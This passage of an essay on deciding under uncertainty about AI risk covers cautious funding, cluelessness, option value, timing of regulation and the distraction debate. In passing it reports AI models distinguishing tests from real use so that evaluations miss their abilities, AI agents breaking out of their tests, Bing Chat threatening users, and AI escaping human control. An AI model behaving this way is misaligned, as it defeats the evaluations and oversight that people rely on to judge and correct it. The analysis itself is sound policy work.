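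That comparison can still mislead a cautious person when the outcome is uncertain. One of their examples, put in terms of lives, involves a coin flip that decides how badly a flood hits a village:

| Plan | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady plan | 20 | 10 |
| Risky plan | 10 | 21 |

The steady plan saves ten people either way. The risky plan has a 50% chance of saving 21 people and otherwise saves nobody. A donor who squares probabilities values the risky plan at 0.25 × 21 = 5.25 lives, so she chooses the steady plan. Yet both plans have a 50% chance of leaving ten survivors, and otherwise the steady plan leaves 20 and the risky plan leaves 21. Anyone who cared only about how many villagers survive would therefore choose the risky plan.

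Donors who are each risk-averse about the difference they make can also do less good as a group. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm, for a net gain of 1.9 lives. A risky project has a one-half chance of saving four lives and otherwise saves none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If each donor squares the probability of success, a risky project is worth only one life to them, so both choose the safe project, for a total gain of 3.8. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives.

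The same thing happens with unknown odds. Suppose one donor bets on red and the other on black, and a winning bet saves 10 lives if placed on Ellsberg's known urn and 10.5 if placed on the unknown urn. If both use the unknown urn, exactly one wins and 10.5 lives are saved for certain. But a donor who puts each colour's chance between 40% and 60%, and whose α is above about 0.62, will choose the known urn. AI funders could make a similar mistake. If one considers funding research that assumes advanced AI will be a controllable tool, and another considers research that assumes it will be an uncontrollable agent, each may find the grant too uncertain, although one of the two assumptions may well be right.

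Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument about groups is not conclusive, because people who care only about the world can also end up with a bad result if they misjudge each other's plans or can't communicate. The flood example has no equivalent for unknown odds. Neither argument shows that choosing A is a mistake, since A is better for the world if the risk of extinction is below 0.125%. But they do undermine one reason for choosing it, which is that the donor will at least know she did some good.

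The best defence of that reason, which does not rely on benevolence, is that it is hard to blame someone for wanting her sacrifices to achieve something. She has only one working life. If she spends it on A, 100 people will be alive because of her. If she spends it on B, there is only a one in 500,000 chance that her work prevents extinction, even if the risk of extinction is 20%.

Greaves and colleagues reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from helping others, it makes little sense to seek it in a way that helps them less. This is a good answer to a donor whose only aim is to help, but it is less convincing to one who openly wants her own life to be meaningful as well. Neither that wish nor the defence based on it carries over well to governments, because the purpose of public spending is not to give ministers' lives meaning.

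### Caution as a reason to split a budget

Buchak also examined when caution justifies dividing money between causes. Her method can be applied to a funder with two equal grants to give. A grant for auditing today's software does 2 units of good if advanced AI turns out to be a controllable tool, and 1 unit if it turns out to be an uncontrollable agent. A grant for safety research does 1 unit of good in the first case and 2 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, every way of using the money does 3 units of good on average, so expected value gives no reason to split the money.

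Caution gives a reason to split the grants between the two kinds. Two grants of the same kind have an even chance of doing 2 or 4 units of good, and squaring the probability of the better outcome reduces their value to 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. One grant of each kind does 3 units for certain. The benefit of splitting depends on how the grants' successes are related. If they were independent, with each still having an even chance of doing 2 units, the split would be worth about 2.6. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be worth 2.5, the same as two grants of one kind.

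For a funder who dislikes unknown odds, splitting the money reduces the ambiguity only when a low probability of success for one grant means a high probability for the other. That is true here because AI will be either a tool or an agent, so the funder can know that the split does 3 units of good without knowing the odds.

These results assume that the world is otherwise equally good in either case. Suppose instead that uncontrollable AI makes the world 3 units worse. For a funder who is cautious about the world, two safety grants are then worth 1.25, one safety grant and one audit are worth 0.75, and two audits are worth 0.25. She should put everything into safety research, because it does the most good in the worse case. If other funders already spend heavily on one cause, a cautious funder may also want to give her whole budget to the other. Diminishing returns are a separate reason to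 split a budget, even for funders who aren't cautious.

### Programmes that might do harm

So far we have assumed that B can only help or do nothing, but safety work can also backfire. For example, research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable and speed up the race to build stronger ones. Suppose that, at a 20% risk of extinction, B's effect could range from 8,000 lives lost to 16,000 saved, and that both figures shrink in proportion if the risk is lower.

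This makes the pessimist who cares about the world switch to A, because in the worst case B now leaves 1,600,008,100 expected deaths and A leaves 1.6 billion. People who are cautious about the difference they make also pick A at a much lower level of pessimism than before, once α exceeds about 0.66 instead of 0.99.

Alpha-maximin goes further and favours A even for an optimist who cares about the world. The death toll is lowest when the risk of extinction is zero, where A leaves no deaths and B leaves 100. A therefore has both the better worst case and the better best case, so the possibility that B saves 16,000 people doesn't affect the result. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that rules of this kind give the most extreme probabilities too much weight. The objection is sound here because, at a 20% risk, anyone who thinks B has more than about a 34% chance of saving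 the 16,000, and otherwise loses the 8,000, should expect B to do more good than A.

The harder problem is that people may have no basis for choosing that percentage, which philosophers call *cluelessness*. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless kind from a troubling one. Helping an old lady across the road illustrates the harmless kind. It slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. These effects won't actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects that each make the world one unit better or worse, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. But the unknown effects do cancel in expected value, because there is no more reason to think that helping her will lead to a future dictator than that walking past will.

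Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where people have specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Programme B fits this description. The argument that safety research prevents accidents and the argument that it speeds up AI development are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as equally strong. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

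Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes the problem as one of fragile beliefs. On that view, a funder might have a best guess about whether B helps but know that a little more evidence or thought could easily overturn it.

### Whether near-term work escapes the problem

Near-term work looks safer because its immediate effects are known. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) questions this by comparing two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation seems obviously better than the Make-A-Wish Foundation. It hands out bed nets and, on the estimates the paper cites, saves a young child's life for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish.

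But saving children may increase the population, or may lead parents to have fewer children, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. A larger population could do more damage to the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these changes might slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction, and that effect could matter far more than the lives the nets save directly.

Mogensen combines this with the *maximality rule*, which ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value under every admissible probability. He thinks granting wishes will have the higher expected value under at least one of them. If so, someone who cares only about the total good doesn't have to prefer the nets. The rule also doesn't rank A and B, even if B can't backfire, because A is better if the risk of extinction is zero and B is better if it is 20%.

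Programme A's benefit of 100 lives is certain only if we count just its effects on patients. A would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one in 80 million, counting only people now alive. Better hospital software might make the public trust AI too readily, or it might teach regulators skills that they later use on more dangerous systems. Nobody can estimate such effects to one part in 80 million. The programmes still differ because A's intended effect is known, while B's effect might be the opposite of what its funders want. That favours A for people who give little weight to remote effects, but not for people who count all effects equally.

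Cluelessness does not automatically favour work on existential risk either. Mogensen points out that there is no good evidence that efforts to prevent extinction work, and he doubts that the maximality rule would require anyone to support them.

It is hard to believe that nobody can say whether bed nets do more good than Batman costumes, and Mogensen is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are right. He says he can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must range so widely. But he lacks a theory of choice that supports the rankings, takes the far future into account and doesn't understate how uncertain people are.

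The maximality rule also has the odd consequence that someone may pass up a certain gain. Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 20% and 80%. One bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and another wins $15 if it doesn't rain and loses $10 if it does. Taking both bets gains $5 whatever the weather, but the rule allows someone who is offered them one after the other to turn down both.

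Greaves takes a more relaxed view, noting that people face complex cluelessness when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and governments face it when they decide whether to go to war. Most people settle such questions somewhat arbitrarily, without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors should do the same, or perhaps their discomfort has some other source.

It is also uncertain whether humanity's long-term survival would be good. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points to the poor record of long-range forecasts. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political and economic predictions approached chance after about five years. Yet some calculations of the value of preventing extinction assume that life will be good for 100 million years or more. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the expected value of the long-term future falls from at least 10²⁸ to zero.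 Preventing extinction is then about as valuable as saving the lives of the people who would die in it, and some global health charities do more good for the money.

This argument would not change B's figures, because they already leave out future generations. The zero also requires good and bad futures to balance exactly, which is hard to defend when the reasons for hope and for fear are so different. If good futures were more likely than bad ones by one in a billion, a future with stakes of 10²⁸ would have an expected value of 10¹⁹.

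### Settling for what is good enough

*Robust satisficing* is a way of choosing when people can't settle on probabilities. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed computer methods that use this idea. In one study, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a mixture of both under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The mixture could beat the tax alone if, for instance, people's preferences varied and the new technology became cheaper as more of them used it.

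To apply the idea to A and B, give equal weight to every risk of extinction from 0 to 20% and, where B might backfire, to every effect between its worst and its best. The table shows how much of the range each programme satisfies:

| Good enough means saving at least | A | B, if it can't backfire | B, if it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lives | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 1,000 lives | 0% | 94% | 51% |

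A wins if the target is saving 100 lives, and B wins if the target is 1,000, even when B might backfire. The method clarifies the disagreement, but someone still has to choose the target. These targets are also for what each programme achieves, so a funder who uses them is again judging the difference she makes. A target for the world's death toll would hardly distinguish the programmes, because neither changes an expected toll of 1.6 billion by more than about one part in 100,000.

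Mogensen and Thorstad defend the focus on "good enough" by comparing probabilities to voters. Suppose 60% of voters want a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40% want only a tax. If the ballot has two versions of the mixture and its supporters split equally between them, the tax wins with 40% of the vote to 30% for each mixture. Letting people vote for every option they find acceptable avoids this. Similarly, an option that is satisfactory under most probabilities shouldn't lose because a similar option is slightly better under some of them.

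They also raise the serious objection that measuring how much of a range an option satisfies looks a lot like assigning probabilities to the range. The table's percentages depend on giving equal weight to equal steps in the risk. If the range instead runs from one in a million to 20%, with equal weight for each tenfold increase, the share in which B saves at least 100 lives (assuming it can't backfire) falls from 99% to 42%.

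Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this problem doesn't arise if the evidence doesn't support any single probability. The probabilities in the range are then not rival candidates for the correct one, so giving them weights doesn't mean saying how likely each is to be correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. It also doesn't help when planners count possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen. Experience can't yet settle whether the method works for long-term policy, because nobody has seen the long-run results of decisions made with it.

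## Whether to act now or wait for better evidence

Governments can wait for better evidence of how dangerous AI is before they act. If the danger turns out to be small, they will have saved the cost of precautions. But the evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it matters for irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land, and Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits will build too readily, because the comparison leaves out what the planner could learn by waiting.

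Suppose a dam worth 100 would flood a valley. The valley is worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, and a survey will show which within a year. The valley's average value is 90, so building now gains 10 on average. Waiting loses 5 in electricity, but the planner can then choose not to build if the valley turns out to be worth 140. That gains 55 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 27.5 on average. A planner who waited but built regardless of the survey would gain only 5 on average, so being able to use the survey is worth 22.5.

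It is better to wait before damming a valley, because the flooding can't be undone and the dam can still be built later. If a developer were about to clear the valley, the same reasoning would favour buying it immediately to protect it. Economists who study climate change have to weigh irreversible losses on both sides. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which favours cutting emissions early, but money spent on cuts that prove unnecessary can't be recovered, which favours waiting.

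The same conflict arises with AI. Building a dangerous system may be irreversible, which is a reason to hold off, but years spent without preparing for one cannot be recovered.

### A two-period example

Suppose AI is dangerous with probability 0.1 and that the danger, if real, will cost 100 in the second period. For a price of 1, a government can make preparations that halve the loss. It can do this now or wait for a warning. A warning comes only if the danger is real, and it comes in time with probability w. The expected costs are:

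Prepare now: 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6

Wait: 0.1 × [w × (1 + 50) + (1 − w) × 100] = 10 − 4.9w

Waiting has a lower expected loss than preparing now only if w, the probability that a warning comes in time, exceeds 4/4.9, or about 0.82. If a warning is certain to come in time, waiting lowers the expected loss by just 0.9, because it avoids the loss of 1 from preparing in the 90% of cases where there is no danger. If no warning will come, waiting raises the expected loss by 4.

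The required value of w depends on how likely the danger is:

| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if w exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 100% | Never cheaper |

The bottom row describes harms that are already documented, such as hospital software that misses sepsis. There is no reason to wait for evidence that these harms are real, though people may still want to learn which remedy works best.

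Fast progress matters because it lowers w, the probability that a warning comes in time. Suppose the time between a clear warning and the danger itself averages 20 years and follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of the danger arriving in the next month stays the same until it arrives. If preparations take three years, w is e^(−3/20), or 0.86. The expected loss from waiting is then 5.8, slightly less than from preparing now. If AI progresses twice as fast and the average gap shrinks to ten years, w falls to 0.74 and the expected loss from waiting rises to 6.4, which makes preparing now the better choice even though the danger is no more likely than before.

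Nobody knows the real gap, and the example uses a high estimate of how much preparation helps. If preparing removed only a tenth of the loss, its benefit would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, equal to its cost, so waiting could never be worse than preparing.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious danger if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report recommends no particular policy. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies.

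Some of the delay arises because models are hard to test. They have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may miss what they can do. Some harms also hardly show up in tests. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks.

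Companies also know things about their systems that they don't publish. Capabilities improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to write. The report also lags behind AI progress. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not cover the AI agents that broke out of their tests in summer 2026 or METR's finding that progress had nearly doubled in speed.

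*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting can be a way to delay. It quotes a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. It compares these with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill on similar grounds. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, said that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

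The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By 1965 the evidence was already strong, and the US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Casper and colleagues also chose cases where the danger turned out to be real. A fair test would include cases where people demanded precautions against something that proved harmless.

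Their better argument is that the existing evidence is biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to put hazards in writing, because the documents may turn up in court. Researchers can easily test whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtler biases in how it describes people are much harder to measure.

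These gaps hide present harms as well as future ones. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at Stanford, who called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because, he said, there was no massive evidence of such discrimination. Demanding proof can delay work on near-term harms or existential risk.

They propose treating two kinds of rules differently. *Substantive* rules limit what companies may do with AI, and thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. *Process* rules govern how companies go about it, for instance by making them register large models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. Thin evidence is a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce more evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 such measures, while the United Kingdom and the United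 States had each adopted one.

In the two-period example, process rules raise w. Critics may object that process rules lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators that more regulation was needed, and that informing such decisions is the purpose of evidence. This answer is convincing as long as the reports are informative, but a company can fill in a form about its risk assessments without learning anything new about its models.

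### Learning by waiting and learning by use

So far the example has assumed that learning just happens. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how quickly a society should adopt a technology while it learns about the dangers. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors using it can't switch back.

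The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more sectors can safely start using the technology. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

A technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. Suppose a sector produces 1 unit of output a year with the old technology and 1.2 with the new one. The new technology has a 10% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster has a 10% chance of occurring each year, and the sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. The chance of being stuck in a disaster is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5% a year.

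A stuck sector loses the output of the old technology. With 1% growth and future losses discounted at 5% a year, that is worth 1/(0.05 − 0.01) = 25. Suppose the new technology also does damage worth 0.3 a year more than it produces, and that this net damage grows as the technology improves:

| | New technology improves 2% a year | New technology improves 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain this year from adopting | 0.20 | 0.20 |
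| Value of future net damage | 0.3/(0.05 − 0.02) = 10 | 0.3/(0.05 − 0.04) = 30 |
| Total loss if stuck | 35 | 55 |
| Expected loss (0.5% of the total) | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Better choice | Adopt | Wait |

Faster improvement makes the disaster much worse without changing what the sector gains this year. But it also makes the new technology more useful sooner, which can speed up adoption at first. In the model, the case for slower adoption outweighs this effect only after some time has passed.

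Unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by sector or, if these aren't practical, bans in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Years without an AI disaster may offer little reassurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a disaster is coming. If it would take ten years to arrive on average, ten quiet years lower that chance to 3.9%. If it would take 100 years, they lower it only to 9.1%. Casper and colleagues point out that *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Even with a 1 in 100 risk per launch, nine successes in a row had a 91% chance of happening, so they gave engineers very little reason to change their minds about the risk.

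The model also fits extinction less well than it fits other harms. It assumes that damage is proportional to the number of sectors that use the technology, so keeping AI out of half the economy halves the damage. But a system that escapes human control could kill people in sectors that had never used it. Slowing adoption would help much less against that danger than slowing the development of the most capable systems.

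The economist Joshua Gans objects to this model's assumption about how people learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he argues that many harms come to light only when people use a technology, so faster adoption may be the better way to find them.

His argument works well if mistakes are reversible. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being harmful. Using it brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 per period. Adopting it everywhere has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 in the first period but shows for certain whether it is harmful. In the second period people keep it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 on average. The total is 0.5, so adopting the product is worthwhile despite the expected loss in the first period. If people could not withdraw it, the second period would also be worth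 −0.2 and the total would be −0.4.

This reasoning suits hospital software, which a hospital can try out, monitor and switch off, but not a danger that would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and threats to computer security, and treats the fear of superhuman AI separately. A government could therefore allow quick, well-monitored trials of ordinary AI products and still want much more evidence before anyone builds a system that people may be unable to control.

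### Building the ability to act later

Governments can also prepare while they wait. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well if they need to. The paper bases this on four assumptions: AI might transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and might do so within ten years; nobody knows what its benefits and dangers will be; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and competent institutions take years to build.

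The last assumption matters most because it implies that a government that waits for a clear warning may act too late. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire AI experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, collect safety information from companies and help them guard their models against theft. They think the burden on companies would be tiny. They say the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

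In the two-period example, this capacity shortens the time between a warning and a response. With an average gap of ten years, preparations that take three years are finished in time with probability 0.74. If officials already have the staff, information and legal powers to prepare in one year, the probability rises to 0.90 and the cost of waiting falls from 6.4 to 5.6. Waiting is then better than preparing fully now if the capacity costs less than about 0.4.

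Winter and Bullock would set no such limit. They think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited amounts, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect on such an important transition would justify the cost a thousand times over. This doesn't follow, since "some positive effect" could be very small. The same argument would justify unlimited spending on any measure that might help a little, including measures that compete for the same experts.

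It is also unclear whether governments would use the capacity in time. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They cite this to show how hard a bad law would be to undo, but it is equally a reason to doubt that Congress would pass a good one during a crisis. One of their proposals, the *if-then rule*, helps with this problem. Legislators pass the rule in advance, and it takes effect only when something specific happens, for instance when a model is found to be capable of helping amateurs make biological weapons. The rule works only if someone detects the trigger, and Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can miss dangerous abilities.

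Opponents of regulation may worry that a government with more power will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and they left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They believe the American government has already abused powers meant for use against foreign enemies, by punishing Anthropic for positions it took in a contract negotiation. Their proposals therefore lack the fastest tool for a real emergency, but leaving it out is reasonable if concentrated power is itself one of the dangers.

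Another approach is to lengthen the gap by slowing AI development. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next leading model by six weeks, to January 2027. The company also asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help improve their successors. In the two-period example, an extra 90 days raises w only from 0.74 to 0.76. A short pause can give regulators time to finish work they have already started, but far too little time to build an institution.

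### Preparing for an early arrival

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued that people who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive can make two opposite mistakes. One is to pick whichever plausible date suits them. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because experts also consider it plausible that it won't erupt. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to go away. Ord expects it to last until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only hasty and clumsy responses will be possible.

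He recommends *hedging* by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. To work out how much more, suppose a funder divides a budget between work that helps only if AI arrives within five years and work that helps only if it arrives later. Suppose also that each doubling of the money spent on either kind adds the same amount of good. The best share for each kind is then proportional to the probability of its case multiplied by how much the work matters in that case.

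If early arrival has a 20% chance, as Ord believes, and the work matters equally in both cases, the funder should spend 20% on preparing for early arrival. If the work matters twice as much in the early case because so few others have prepared, the share rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. It reaches half only if the work matters four times as much. Ord thinks governments, universities and charities should hedge more than they do. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date instead of hedging.

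### The case for patience

Early work may not fit the systems that eventually arrive. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. California's 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock, who give both examples, add that rules are often hard to change once they are in place, so regulating too early can also have irreversible effects.

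In the two-period example, the case for waiting is much stronger if early preparations fit the eventual problem poorly. Suppose preparing now would remove only a quarter of the loss, while preparing after a warning would still remove half. Preparing now then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.1 × 75 = 8.5, and waiting is better whenever w exceeds about 0.31, instead of 0.82. But if a government that prepares now can also pay a second time to update its preparations after a warning, waiting is better only if w exceeds 0.6. Early work therefore deserves more support when it can be revised cheaply, and a team of experts is easier to redirect than a legal definition is to amend.

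Long timelines also favour work that takes years to produce results. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He says that a decade ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best option about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. In Jones's model, a more distant danger lowered the best share of income to spend on safety each year, which is a related reason for patience.

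The third reason for patience is that failed warnings damage credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes without a catastrophe, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He writes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Suppose the government faces the gamble in the two-period example again ten years later. Preparing for it then would be worth 4 on average, the difference between 10 and 6. If a false alarm now made the government 25 percentage points less likely to prepare the next time, the expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.9, nearly as much as the preparations cost. Including this loss lowers the value of w at which waiting becomes better from 0.82 to 0.63.

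Ord has no measurements of how much trust a failed warning destroys, so the 25 points are only an assumption. A warning that works can also look like one that failed. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs because they expected many computers to misread the new year's date. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much danger.

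Giving a range of dates would avoid part of this problem. Someone who says that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years has not made a mistake if it doesn't arrive by then. A government can also prepare without making an alarming public prediction, for example by hiring experts and collecting incident reports.

### Near-term harms that are hard to undo

Irreversibility is a reason to pay attention to some near-term harms as well as to existential risk, even though nothing is more permanent than extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if it becomes clear that students learn less with them, because by then teachers would have redesigned their courses around chatbots and students would have grown used to them. "Impossible" is probably too strong, since many schools have banned mobile phones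 after years of allowing them, but a later ban wouldn't make up for what students had failed to learn in the meantime.

Institutions can disappear in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues report early signs that demand for junior workers is falling in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. If employers stop training beginners for ten years, few experienced people may be left to check the AI's work. A local newspaper that closes because readers get their news from chatbots loses its reporters and their contacts, and a later subsidy might not bring them back.

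A harm can be permanent for its victims without being permanent for society. A court that detains someone because of a faulty risk score can't give back the time, but it can stop using the software tomorrow. If the software causes 50 wrongful detentions a year, waiting three years for a better study means 150 more, though the court could fix the problem just as easily afterwards. Those detentions are a strong reason to act quickly. Option value adds another only when delay also makes the remedy harder, as it may in schools and newsrooms.

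Releasing an open model is the clearest case of an irreversible near-term choice. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than with other models. If the model turns out to be good at making fake sexual images of real people, a later law can punish those who use it that way but can't take it off their computers. Testing the model for three months before release delays its benefits by that long, but as with the dam, the developer can still release it afterwards.

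## Whether concern about existential risk distracts from present harms

The *distraction claim* is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to AI's near-term harms. Critics have mostly asserted it without testing it. If it is true, warnings about extinction let biased software and AI fraud go uncorrected for longer, even if nobody moves money from one cause to the other.

The best evidence on whether concern about existential risk distracts from present harms comes from studies of what individuals worry about, which have found little sign of distraction. Researchers know much less about whether it distracts newspapers, parliaments and funders, whose time and money are more obviously limited.

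### The argument and its premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from newspaper articles and blog posts:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - Hype and investment in AI increase.
   - Technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
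   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Politicians focus their legislation on possible future systems.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Swoboda and six colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They judge the argument largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so their reasons deserve a close look.

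Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the simplest explanation is ChatGPT, which attracted investors and frightened people at the same time. That fits the timing, but they go too far when they say there is no evidence that fear of AI has increased investment. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and of Anthropic in 2021 said they wanted to make powerful AI safe, so concern about the danger helped create two of the companies now racing to build powerful AI. Marcus's stronger claim, that every new warning brings in more money, is harder to assess because he doesn't compare investment before and after the warnings. Even if warnings do increase investment, that wouldn't have to distract from present harms, since some of the money could pay for fixing them.

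Executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics and others without a financial stake also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated policy debates by playing risks down. Their best point is that fear of extinction makes self-regulation harder to defend. Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, supports this. In it, 86% of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. If executives hoped that talk of extinction would persuade the public to let them regulate themselves, it hasn't, though the poll doesn't show who gets meetings with ministers.

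Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies steer the debate towards the future. They point out that Google's chief executive called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety problems. These examples are weak evidence, because an apology after a public embarrassment reveals little about what a company prefers to discuss, and a company can silence its staff while its chief executive talks about superintelligence. In a 2024 master's dissertation, Avila found that OpenAI's communications emphasise future existential threats and may obscure present harms. That is one person's reading of one company, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

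Legislation provides better evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The veto is a weak test of the distraction claim, because the people worried about catastrophe lost. A better test came in autumn 2025, when Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, two weeks later, one protecting users of companion chatbots.

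Swoboda and colleagues also argue that the four effects need not distract anyone, because one cause can gain attention without another losing it. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may consider this useless. They therefore accept that there may be some distraction but deny that it is large.

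### Where one concern could displace the other

Concern about existential risk could distract institutions from present harms without distracting the public. There is no obvious reason a person can't worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but a newspaper has only one front page, a parliament has a fixed number of sitting days, and a foundation has a limited budget.

Even if total attention is fixed, existential risk may draw it from subjects unrelated to AI. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 technology stories a month. Ten are about AI, with eight on near-term harms and two on extinction. After a famous researcher resigns in alarm, the paper replaces 20 stories about phones and video games with stories about AI, and now runs 12 on near-term harms and 18 on extinction. The share of AI stories about near-term harms has fallen from 80% to 40%, but the number of such stories has risen from eight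 to 12.

Readers are learning more about near-term harms than before, although a critic who looked only at the percentages would conclude that existential risk is distracting from them. Percentages can mislead about research in the same way, because work on biased software loses a researcher if one of its own switches to studying extinction, but not if a physicist does.

### The finite pool of worry

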